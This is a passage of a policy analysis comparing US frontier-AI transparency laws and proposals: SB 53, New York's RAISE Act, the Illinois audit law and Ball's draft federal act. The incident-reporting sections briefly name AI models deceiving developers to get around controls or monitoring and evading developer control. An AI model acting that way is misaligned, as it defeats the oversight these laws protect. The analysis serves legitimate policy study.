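The last of these is close to a safety case. Most of the rest of the 2024 op-ed is about a separate point, the danger of AI improving rapidly in secret. Kapoor and colleagues wanted the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities, the guidelines companies try to instil in their models, and the companies' methods of alignment and control. They also wanted the public to hear about relevant safety incidents and test results.

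Both sides could agree on disclosure because neither had to accept the other's forecast. If AI research speeds up dramatically, the public will need a warning, and if it does not, disclosure still helps people judge ordinary products and their risks. The two sides still disagree about how to control AI. AI 2027 argues that other controls will fail once AI becomes superhuman, which makes solving alignment extremely important, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those other controls. They have also explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

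The auditing recommendation is the main step beyond Kokotajlo's agreement with Ball, who had objected to government testers. Kapoor and colleagues thought governments could help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. This suggests that the dispute over inspection depends more on trust in government than on expectations of how soon powerful AI will arrive. But their agreement was also easier to reach because it did not specify who would choose or pay the auditors, which companies the rules would cover, or when a company would have to publish anything.

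### Analysts who stayed outside

Other deregulation-minded analysts focused on limiting new rules, or on who should write them. Thierer argued for a national approach and cited President Trump's call in July 2025 for one federal standard that would override state laws. That October, scholars at the International Center for Law & Economics urged the White House to practise "strategic forbearance", warning that premature rules could stifle AI before anyone knew what it could do (ICLE, 2025). The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI development, told California's working group in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that existing laws could often be enough.

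A federal disclosure law might satisfy Thierer's demand for a single standard, but it would be harder to reconcile with forbearance or with the view that existing law is usually enough.

### The proposals compared

| Measure | TIME, October 2024 | Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 | Asterisk, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing new capabilities during development | Yes | No | No | In general terms |
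| Model spec | Yes | No | No | In general terms |
| Safety framework | Implied | Yes, as safety practices | Yes | Yes, as safety measures |
| Safety case | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in substance |
| Test results or model card | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047's text | Possibly beyond breaches of law | Through a ban on false statements | Stronger, no details |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | No | In general terms |
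| Outside evaluation | No | Yes, with a safe harbour | No | Yes, with audits and a safe harbour |

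## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they published. It contains no duty of reasonable care and never directly forbids a company to release a model. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that it leaves out two other unpopular parts of SB 1047, which would have made developers build a way to shut their models down and made cloud computing companies check who their customers were.

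### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 defines two tiers of developers, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

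California's law counts affiliates, which avoids the subsidiary loophole in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. But it measures revenue, while their statute measures research spending. So a company that spends $3 billion a year on research but has no revenue yet is not a "large frontier developer" under California's law, however big its models are. If it trains only small reasoning models, using 5 × 10^25 operations each, it is not a "frontier developer" either.

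SB 53 settles one dispute about how to count operations by including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes after the original training run. The definition does not mention failed runs or the computing power one model uses to generate training data for another, so companies and the state could still disagree about those.

The California bill's main publishing duties apply to a covered company's frontier models, those above 10^26 operations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as targeting companies and not models, which is only partly right. A small, capable model like OpenAI's o1-mini would probably fall outside these duties even though OpenAI is covered. The hybrid rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered would have covered such a model once any other OpenAI model passed the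 threshold.

Singer and Phillips-Robins cite estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold in October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology cannot change the definitions itself, but from January 2027 it must advise the legislature every year on whether to change them.

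### What companies must publish

Most of the duties depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
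- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An attack on the electric grid by a person who closely directs a model would probably not meet this definition. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack, but Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would not.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models it uses internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework at least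 once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Ball had wanted companies to be able to revise their safety plans, or to depart from them and explain why. SB 53 allows revisions but makes departing from a plan a violation of the law. A company that expects to depart from its plan can still revise it first if it publicly justifies the change.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to comply with its framework.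 A model card that contains the required information is sufficient. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing it, which would now be a violation if the model's training used more than 10^26 operations.

A Stanford Law School article objects that SB 53 does not define an adequate assessment and lets a company release a model that fails the company's own tests. The article overstates the contrast with SB 1047 by crediting that bill with banning models that failed defined safety tests. SB 1047 left developers to design their own tests and barred a release only if an unreasonable risk remained. The objection to SB 53 is still sound, because the law does not require a company to promise in its framework that it will hold back a dangerous model. A company that does make that promise would break the law by releasing such a model.

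Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed allowing redactions without either condition. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

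### What only state officials see

SB 53 covers models a company uses only internally, but the public learns little about them beyond the general approach in the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

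Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law counts four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
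- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably and materially increases catastrophic risk, other than in a test designed to provoke this.

If thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had been hurt yet, SB 1047 could have required a report within 72 hours. SB 53 requires no report until someone is injured, when it may be too late to do much about the theft. Singer and Phillips-Robins also warn that the high threshold for reporting may make it harder for governments to address future harms.

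Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone is harmed. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a developer that finds during routine testing that a model is lying about how well its controls against bioweapons work. It calls the requirement a world first.

Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not reveal which company had which incident.

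### Whistleblowers and penalties

The new whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the disclosure law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

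The company may not punish employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. This protection is stronger than what Kokotajlo said he would accept in his interview with Ball, where he was willing to let companies fire whistleblowers. But the section gives nobody a right to go to the press, so it would not have freed him to criticise OpenAI publicly.

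The whistleblower section also applies to more models than the publishing duties. It covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore report a dangerous model even if the company did not have to publish a transparency report for it.

Large frontier developers must run an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must update the complainant every month and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the complaint. Other employees keep their rights under California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. They lack only the new protection for reporting a danger when the company has broken no law.

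A large frontier developer that breaks the publishing or reporting rules, lies about its safety or fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they face no civil penalty under it if they fail to report incidents as required.

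Transformer suggested that the published frameworks could matter more in later lawsuits over harm, because judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. That would partly answer Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that nobody knew what reasonable care required of AI developers.

### How the bill shrank between July and September

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0. On July 9, 2025, Wiener announced that he would add disclosure duties for the largest developers, according to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's three sponsoring groups. A week later, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out further amendments that strengthened the bill, and Wiener accepted them.

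The bill changed again on September 5, and this time most of the changes weakened it. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | July 2025, with committee amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million for the main duties |
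| Model first crosses a danger threshold | Report to the attorney general | No report |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, independence and any limits on what they could reveal | How far they were involved |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
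| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by the new section |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version had three levels of penalty. A company that unknowingly broke a rule without endangering anyone would have paid up to $10,000, and nothing if it fixed a first violation within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The final law replaced this scale with a single limit. A first minor offence can therefore cost more than under the July version, although the amount must depend on the violation's severity.

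The July version also included something close to a safety case. A large developer would have had to explain in its transparency report why its evidence supported its conclusions about risk, why it had decided to release the model, and how its tests were limited. The signed law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, so a reader may learn that a company judged a model safe enough without learning how it reached that judgement.

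Removing contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection matters because outsiders do much of the testing. The committee pointed out in its September analysis that third-party auditors and third-party red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, are no longer covered. Such a tester may know more about a dangerous capability than most of the company's staff.

The audit provision was dropped even though the committee had given a good reason for it in July, comparing a company that assesses itself to a student grading her own exam. The committee had also answered the objection that there were too few qualified auditors by giving the industry until 2030 to train them.

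### Supporters and opponents

Business groups won several of the changes they had asked for. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations objected to protecting contractors, to letting the attorney general redefine which companies the law covered, and to punishing false statements made without intent. They compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The September amendments removed the protection for contractors and the attorney general's power, made the security disclosures less detailed, and excused honest mistakes.

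The same groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, clearer rules for companies that modify someone else's model, and coverage based on a model's danger instead of its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, as the working group had, to show that a small company can build an influential model. The example is fair, but coverage based on danger would have put duties on many of the small companies that SB 1047's opponents had wanted to protect. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

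On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer described this as a free pass for companies that followed looser rules. The final law has a much narrower provision, which says the Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict.

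Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety organisations, including Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Anthropic wrote that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It also repeated its argument that companies might cut back their voluntary disclosures if the law did not require them.

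Some of SB 1047's opponents were more accepting of SB 53. Nancy Pelosi said the new law had moved much closer to what she and others wanted, Stocktonia reported, and Zoe Lofgren called it "less than perfect" but better than the alternatives. The free-market Reason Foundation praised its limited scope in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Even so, the Senate's final vote on September 13 was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so the disclosure duties had ended the bill's unanimous support.

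Ball had recently left the White House for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In early September he told Transformer that he was about 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of the month, and it did, on September 29. He doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more because they disclosed how they reduced biological risks, but said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". His praise was mild, but it was warmer than his response to SB 1047, which he had attacked the week Wiener introduced it.

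### The four measures from 2024 in California's law

| Measure in the TIME op-ed | Closest clause in SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce major new capabilities during development | Summary of risk assessments when a model is released; confidential summaries about internal use | Weakened |
| Publish the model spec | None; the transparency report lists intended uses and restrictions | Absent |
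| Publish safety cases | Published framework, plus summaries of assessments and results | Weakened |
| Protect whistleblowers as SB 1047 would have | New section of the Labor Code | Adopted, but for fewer people |

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public about a dangerous capability when they first observed it. The July version of SB 53 came close to this by requiring a company to report the first time a model reached a threshold in the company's own safety framework, just as the op-ed let each framework decide what counted. The report would have gone to the attorney general, and the public would have seen only an anonymised yearly summary. The signed law still requires companies to publish their thresholds, but a company doesn't have to tell the public that a particular model has crossed one before releasing it. At release, the public learns this only to the extent that the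 company's own summaries reveal it.

SB 53 does not require companies to publish a model spec. A list of "intended uses" might show that a model is meant for writing code or answering questions, and a list of restrictions might forbid customers to use it for weapons research. Neither would show how the company wants the model to behave when a user's request conflicts with a business customer's instructions. A company might describe in its framework how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but only as a safeguard against catastrophe. Because the law's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's framework, a company could publish a model spec and secretly train its models to follow a different one without breaking the law, as long as the deception concerned neither subject.

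SB 53 also makes voluntary promises binding by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, though a cautious company could respond by promising less. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted whistleblowers to hold companies to "their own commitments", but SB 1047's whistleblower section could not have done this by itself. Under SB 53, an employee who reports a broken promise in the framework is reporting a violation of the law.

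In the earlier hypothetical, testers at a large developer find that a half-trained model has crossed the company's biological-weapons threshold. SB 53 does not require the company to announce this or report it as an incident. If its staff are already using the model and it has assessed the risk of that use, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary that the public does not see, perhaps three months later. The public may first learn of the capability when the company releases the model, and a model that stays internal might never appear in a transparency report. The engineer who discovers that the company never installed the security it promised is better off than she would have been under the TIME proposal. If the promise is in the framework, she can report a violation without proving that anyone is in danger, and either the new section or the older whistleblower law protects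 her. The new section would not protect a contractor who made the same discovery. If the engineer objects only that the company stayed silent for two months, she has no violation to report unless the framework promised an announcement.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still mainly a whistleblower bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than California's final law would be, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

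The California committee's two analyses differ on how much further New York's RAISE Act went than SB 53. In July the committee called independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills. Its September analysis didn't mention audits in New York, even though the audit requirement in SB 53 had just been removed. The July comparison may have relied on an earlier draft of the RAISE Act, and both analyses may have done so in describing the bill's protections for employees and contractors.

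After SB 53 became law, Singer and Phillips-Robins expected it to help supporters of the New York bill, who could argue that their state should at least match California. The law also gave the bill's opponents a milder model to cite. Lofgren, for instance, said that many people in the industry thought California's law was much better than New York's bill, which she called "over the top".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 as passed in June, after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments became law in early 2026. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced most of the bill's terms with California's, including the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

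New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California allows 15 days. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports, so some officials will work mainly on this. California divided the work between an emergency agency and the attorney general. The amended New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

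### Illinois and the return of audits

The Illinois House voted unanimously for the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on May 27, 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The act largely follows the California and New York laws but adds an audit requirement that both states had left out. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

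The rest of the law is closer to New York's than to California's. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Companies must report critical safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

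According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's whistleblower rules and duty to file disclosures with the state begin on January 1, 2027, and its safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The audits will therefore start two years before the ones California dropped would have started.

Audits partly address the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The engineer's employer would have more trouble hiding a failure to install the security it promised, because an auditor would have reason to check. But the auditor checks whether the company keeps safety commitments that the company wrote itself, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. The company also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

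Illinois's use of private auditors fits Ball's views better than state inspection would, though he had hoped private evaluation would develop without a legal mandate. A Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan had also proposed outside audits, along with disclosure requirements, so support for the idea is not limited to one party.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work. This was a change for OpenAI, which had asked Newsom the previous summer to let companies comply through federal or European commitments. Three similar state laws may be easier for a large company to follow than three different ones. According to Dougherty (2026), state lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine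 concluded that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. If so, the Illinois audit may matter well beyond Illinois, since a company's safety framework will usually cover all its operations.

### Where the laws came from

The best-documented source of SB 53 is the working group that Newsom set up after his veto. In the findings included in AGORA's text of the law, the legislature calls the group's principles sound and refers to its report. The committee analyses quote the report at length to explain individual clauses. When Newsom signed the bill, the group's three leaders said in a statement published by his office that the law moved the state towards the principles in their report.

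SB 53 also drew on the companies' own practices. Encode AI and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks, but not consistently enough. These practices explain the requirements for frameworks and model cards better than Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed does, because such documents existed before the op-ed.

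Much of SB 53's structure came from SB 1047, which already included a published safety protocol, incident reports and whistleblower protection. SB 53's internal complaints channel closely follows the one in SB 1047. Ball and Kokotajlo had recommended SB 1047's whistleblower section, but Senator Wiener wrote both bills and would have known about it without their recommendation.

When the committee added the $100 million revenue test in July, it noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. Other similarities between Anthropic's proposal and the bill are harder to explain. Both would require companies to explain redactions and keep old documents for five years. Anthropic published its proposal on July 7 and Wiener's amendments are dated July 8, so neither is likely to have copied the other's published text. They may have drawn on the same earlier documents, or their drafters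 may have talked.

The revenue test also resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of covering companies according to their size. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper, its president helped lead the working group, and Scott Singer of Carnegie was a lead writer of the group's report, so these people could easily have exchanged ideas. But these connections don't show that the revenue test came from the paper. The group's report warned against generic tests of company size, and the committee credited the revenue figure to Anthropic.

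The committee's September analysis cites "AI 2027" in a footnote about when artificial general intelligence might arrive and lists Kokotajlo's organisation among the bill's supporters. It does not mention Ball or the TIME op-ed.

The clause that most resembles the op-ed is the July requirement to report when a model first crossed a danger threshold, which neither the working group nor Anthropic had asked for and which the final law did not include. But the committee gave its own reasons for the clause, quoting warnings in the working group's report from Google and OpenAI that their models were close to the companies' thresholds. It then decided to make companies disclose their thresholds, and treated reporting the first crossing as the next step. Someone who had never read the op-ed could have written the clause for the same reasons.

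Wiener's interest in the subject also predates the op-ed. He told Lawfare that it came from conversations a few years earlier with people he respected in San Francisco's technology community, some of them at AI companies. Those conversations could have included ideas like Ball and Kokotajlo's, but they took place before the two men published anything together.

There is little evidence that the op-ed shaped SB 53's text, since every surviving clause has a better-documented source. It could plausibly have helped the bill by showing legislators that Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, would accept disclosure duties. But the main trade groups kept opposing the bill, and nobody involved in passing it has credited the op-ed with changing a vote.

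Illinois's law adds no separate evidence of the op-ed's influence. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) both trace it to California's and New York's laws. New York's final text borrowed heavily from California's, so any influence the op-ed had on these provisions in New York and Illinois probably came through California's law.

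## Ball's October 2025 draft federal law

Ball had wanted Congress to override state AI laws since 2024, the year he and Kokotajlo called for more disclosure. In the summer of 2025, Congress tried to block state AI laws without offering supporters of those laws anything in return, and failed. That October, soon after leaving the White House, Ball combined an override with disclosure requirements in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and the makers of the most popular chatbots to publish model specs. In exchange, it would bar states from imposing certain duties on AI developers for three years.

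### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained that the ban covered laws that singled out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those against deceptive business practices, if those laws treated AI like other technology that does the same job. Republicans could hope to pass the ban without Democrats because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

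Senators later revised the ban so that a state that kept regulating AI would lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) examined state laws in five areas, including child safety and developer transparency, and warned that the House's ban could void many of them without replacing them with federal laws. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement highlighting the work of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell.

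Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, tried to save the ban by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee. Their compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and a Tennessee act that stops AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent. Critics replied that states could not have enforced even these laws if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support. In a statement quoted in *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online.

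Before dawn on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Jim Steyer of the children's group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. He complained that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level", an objection similar to Blackburn's.

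Supporters of preemption would need the votes of about seven Democratic senators to pass an ordinary bill, as Bullock (2025) pointed out in *AI Federalism*, so a new moratorium would realistically have to come with some federal AI policy. In September, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), Cruz again called for a moratorium and also proposed letting the government suspend federal rules that AI companies said were holding them back. His proposal gave opponents of preemption even less than before, while Ball's draft offered them disclosure.

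### Model specs and children

Ball's draft would require some developers to publish model specs, which California had left out of SB 53. The requirement would apply to anyone who develops a language model mainly for children, however small the company. It would also apply to any developer that averages at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over a year, if minors might foreseeably use its products. The count includes people who log in or connect through the company's API. It would probably exclude people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so a developer of popular open-weight models might not have to publish a spec.

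A spec would have to set out:

- the principles and purposes behind the system's behaviour;
- the rules that no business customer or user can override;
- how the system behaves by default, for example on sensitive topics;
- which instructions take priority when they conflict;
- how the company uses the document in training.

The company would update the spec at least once a year and before material changes to the product. It would keep every old version online with the reasons for each change. An annex would describe how the company protects minors from sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and unlawful contact, how it checks ages, and the results of its tests.

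Ball's draft is much stricter than the op-ed, which did not require a complete document. It defines a spec as "comprehensive, authoritative, and contemporaneous", so a company that secretly trained its public chatbot to follow rules different from those in its spec would be breaking the law. Companies could redact the spec on much the same terms as SB 53 allows.

The draft is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. In *Be It Enacted*, the essay that introduced the draft, Ball gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence. He did not want to make the company publish a spec for a product the public could not use. That is reasonable for a company with no customers. But a company with a popular chatbot might also have a stronger internal model trained towards different goals, and the text does not clearly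 require it to describe that model.

In the essay, Ball credited the model spec idea to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and to an executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government, which Ball had helped to write. He did not mention the op-ed, which had proposed the same document a year earlier. His reasons had also shifted from the public's right to know the goals of powerful systems to mostly the concerns of families, who might want to know what a chatbot would do if their child talked of suicide, or whether its developer had given it a political slant. The annex on minors addressed some of the people who had helped to defeat the moratorium, since parents whose children had died after online harms had lobbied against it.

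Ball counted only OpenAI as already publishing its spec, so he evidently did not include Anthropic's constitution. Either way, the draft would have required several large companies to publish something new. Ball joined OpenAI in 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

### Safety frameworks and the $1 billion test

Ball's draft would require a developer to publish a safety framework once it and its affiliates had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. The definition of that research closely follows the one in Ball's paper with Ramakrishnan. Counting affiliates' spending closes the subsidiary loophole in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute.

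The draft's threshold works out at about $333 million a year, well below the $1 billion in a single year that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested. A startup that steadily spends $400 million a year would be exempt under their Carnegie proposal, but the draft would cover it after two and a half years. The draft would also cover a company with huge research costs and no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Ball wanted it to cover Safe Superintelligence for this reason. His opposite example was Character.AI, which made popular companion chatbots. It probably had enough users to have to publish a spec but spent too little on research to need a framework.

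Much of the framework's required content resembles that of California's SB 53, and Ball wrote that he had built on the signed law. His draft goes further in one important respect, by requiring a company to state the conditions under which it would stop training or deploying a model. SB 53 makes this optional. Under Ball's draft, the company would still choose the conditions and could choose ones it never expected to meet.

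Ball's draft also defines catastrophic risk differently from California's SB 53. It requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's figure, or more than $1 billion of damage. But unlike SB 53, it counts any cyberattack on that scale, even if a person closely directs the model.

In other respects the draft requires less than California's law does. A developer would not have to publish a report on each new model or the results of its tests. The draft also does not require a safety case, or expressly require a company to follow the framework it publishes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably treat a broken public promise as deception, but California's law expressly requires companies to follow their frameworks. Bullock called Ball's transparency requirements slightly stronger than those in existing state laws, which is true of the model spec and the stopping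 conditions but not of the draft as a whole.

### Incidents without a direct duty to report

The draft lists five kinds of critical safety incident. They include the theft of unreleased model weights and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls outside a test, both of which count even if nobody has been hurt. Another is the first time a model reaches a danger threshold in the company's own framework, which is essentially the first measure in Ball and Kokotajlo's op-ed. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had a similar clause, but legislators removed it before the law passed, so Ball cannot have taken this item from the signed law. He may have taken it from the op-ed or the earlier version of the bill.

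However, the draft does not directly require a company to report these incidents. The company must instead explain in its framework whom it will notify, inside and outside the company, and how quickly. It must promise faster reports when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and set a time limit for the rest. Because the company chooses the limit and the recipient, it could promise to tell one federal office within 90 days and still comply, whereas the op-ed called for telling the public.

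Unlike SB 53, Ball's draft treats the crossing of the biological-weapons threshold in the earlier hypothetical as a critical incident, but what happens next depends on what the company wrote in its framework. The draft has no whistleblower clause, so it doesn't help the engineer who discovers missing security. Its last sections cover enforcement, trade secrets and the act's relation to other laws.

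The draft's most surprising omission is whistleblower protection. In 2024 Ball called such protection essential if the government does not audit companies, and his draft requires no audits. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since employee protection is not one of the four areas of state law that the draft preempts. An engineer in California could still report a serious danger under SB 53's whistleblower section, but one in a state with weaker laws might have no protection.

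### Liability in the courts, enforcement by the FTC

Ball could propose so few rules because he expected the courts to do much of the regulating. In the essay, he argued that judges were already applying the common law, including negligence law, to AI. AI also lacks the broad protection that internet platforms have against lawsuits over what their users post, which he considered a major difference. He concluded that no new liability law was needed for the next few years, though he thought the common law might eventually need large changes for the AI industry to stay healthy.

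Under the draft, courts would have to consider two facts in a lawsuit over harm from AI. One is how the developer distributed the model, such as through a hosted service or as weights that anyone can download. The other is who had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to change how the system worked in that situation. If a hospital uses a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers and it gives fatal advice, the developer may well have had material control. The developer has a better defence if a stranger downloaded its model, removed the safety features and used it in a crime.

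The draft creates no presumption for or against anyone, so courts would only have to weigh these facts, and the section might change few verdicts. Ball's 2024 draft with Chau and Lindberg presumed that users were responsible for misuse. Dropping that presumption brought him closer to Ramakrishnan.

The FTC would enforce the disclosure duties as it enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, with civil penalties and court orders. The draft does not set penalty amounts. The FTC could write rules on how to count users, when an updated model needs new tests, and what format the documents should take. The Commerce Department could set up a programme to recognise independent evaluators, but no company would have to hire one. State attorneys general would have no role.

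### What states could not do for three years

From the day the act became law, states could not impose new duties on AI developers in four areas, insofar as those duties governed how developers build, train, test or release models:

- algorithmic pricing, in which AI sets or recommends prices;
- algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending;
- disclosure about AI systems, including their capabilities and safety assessments;
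- mental health, including compulsive use and self-harm.

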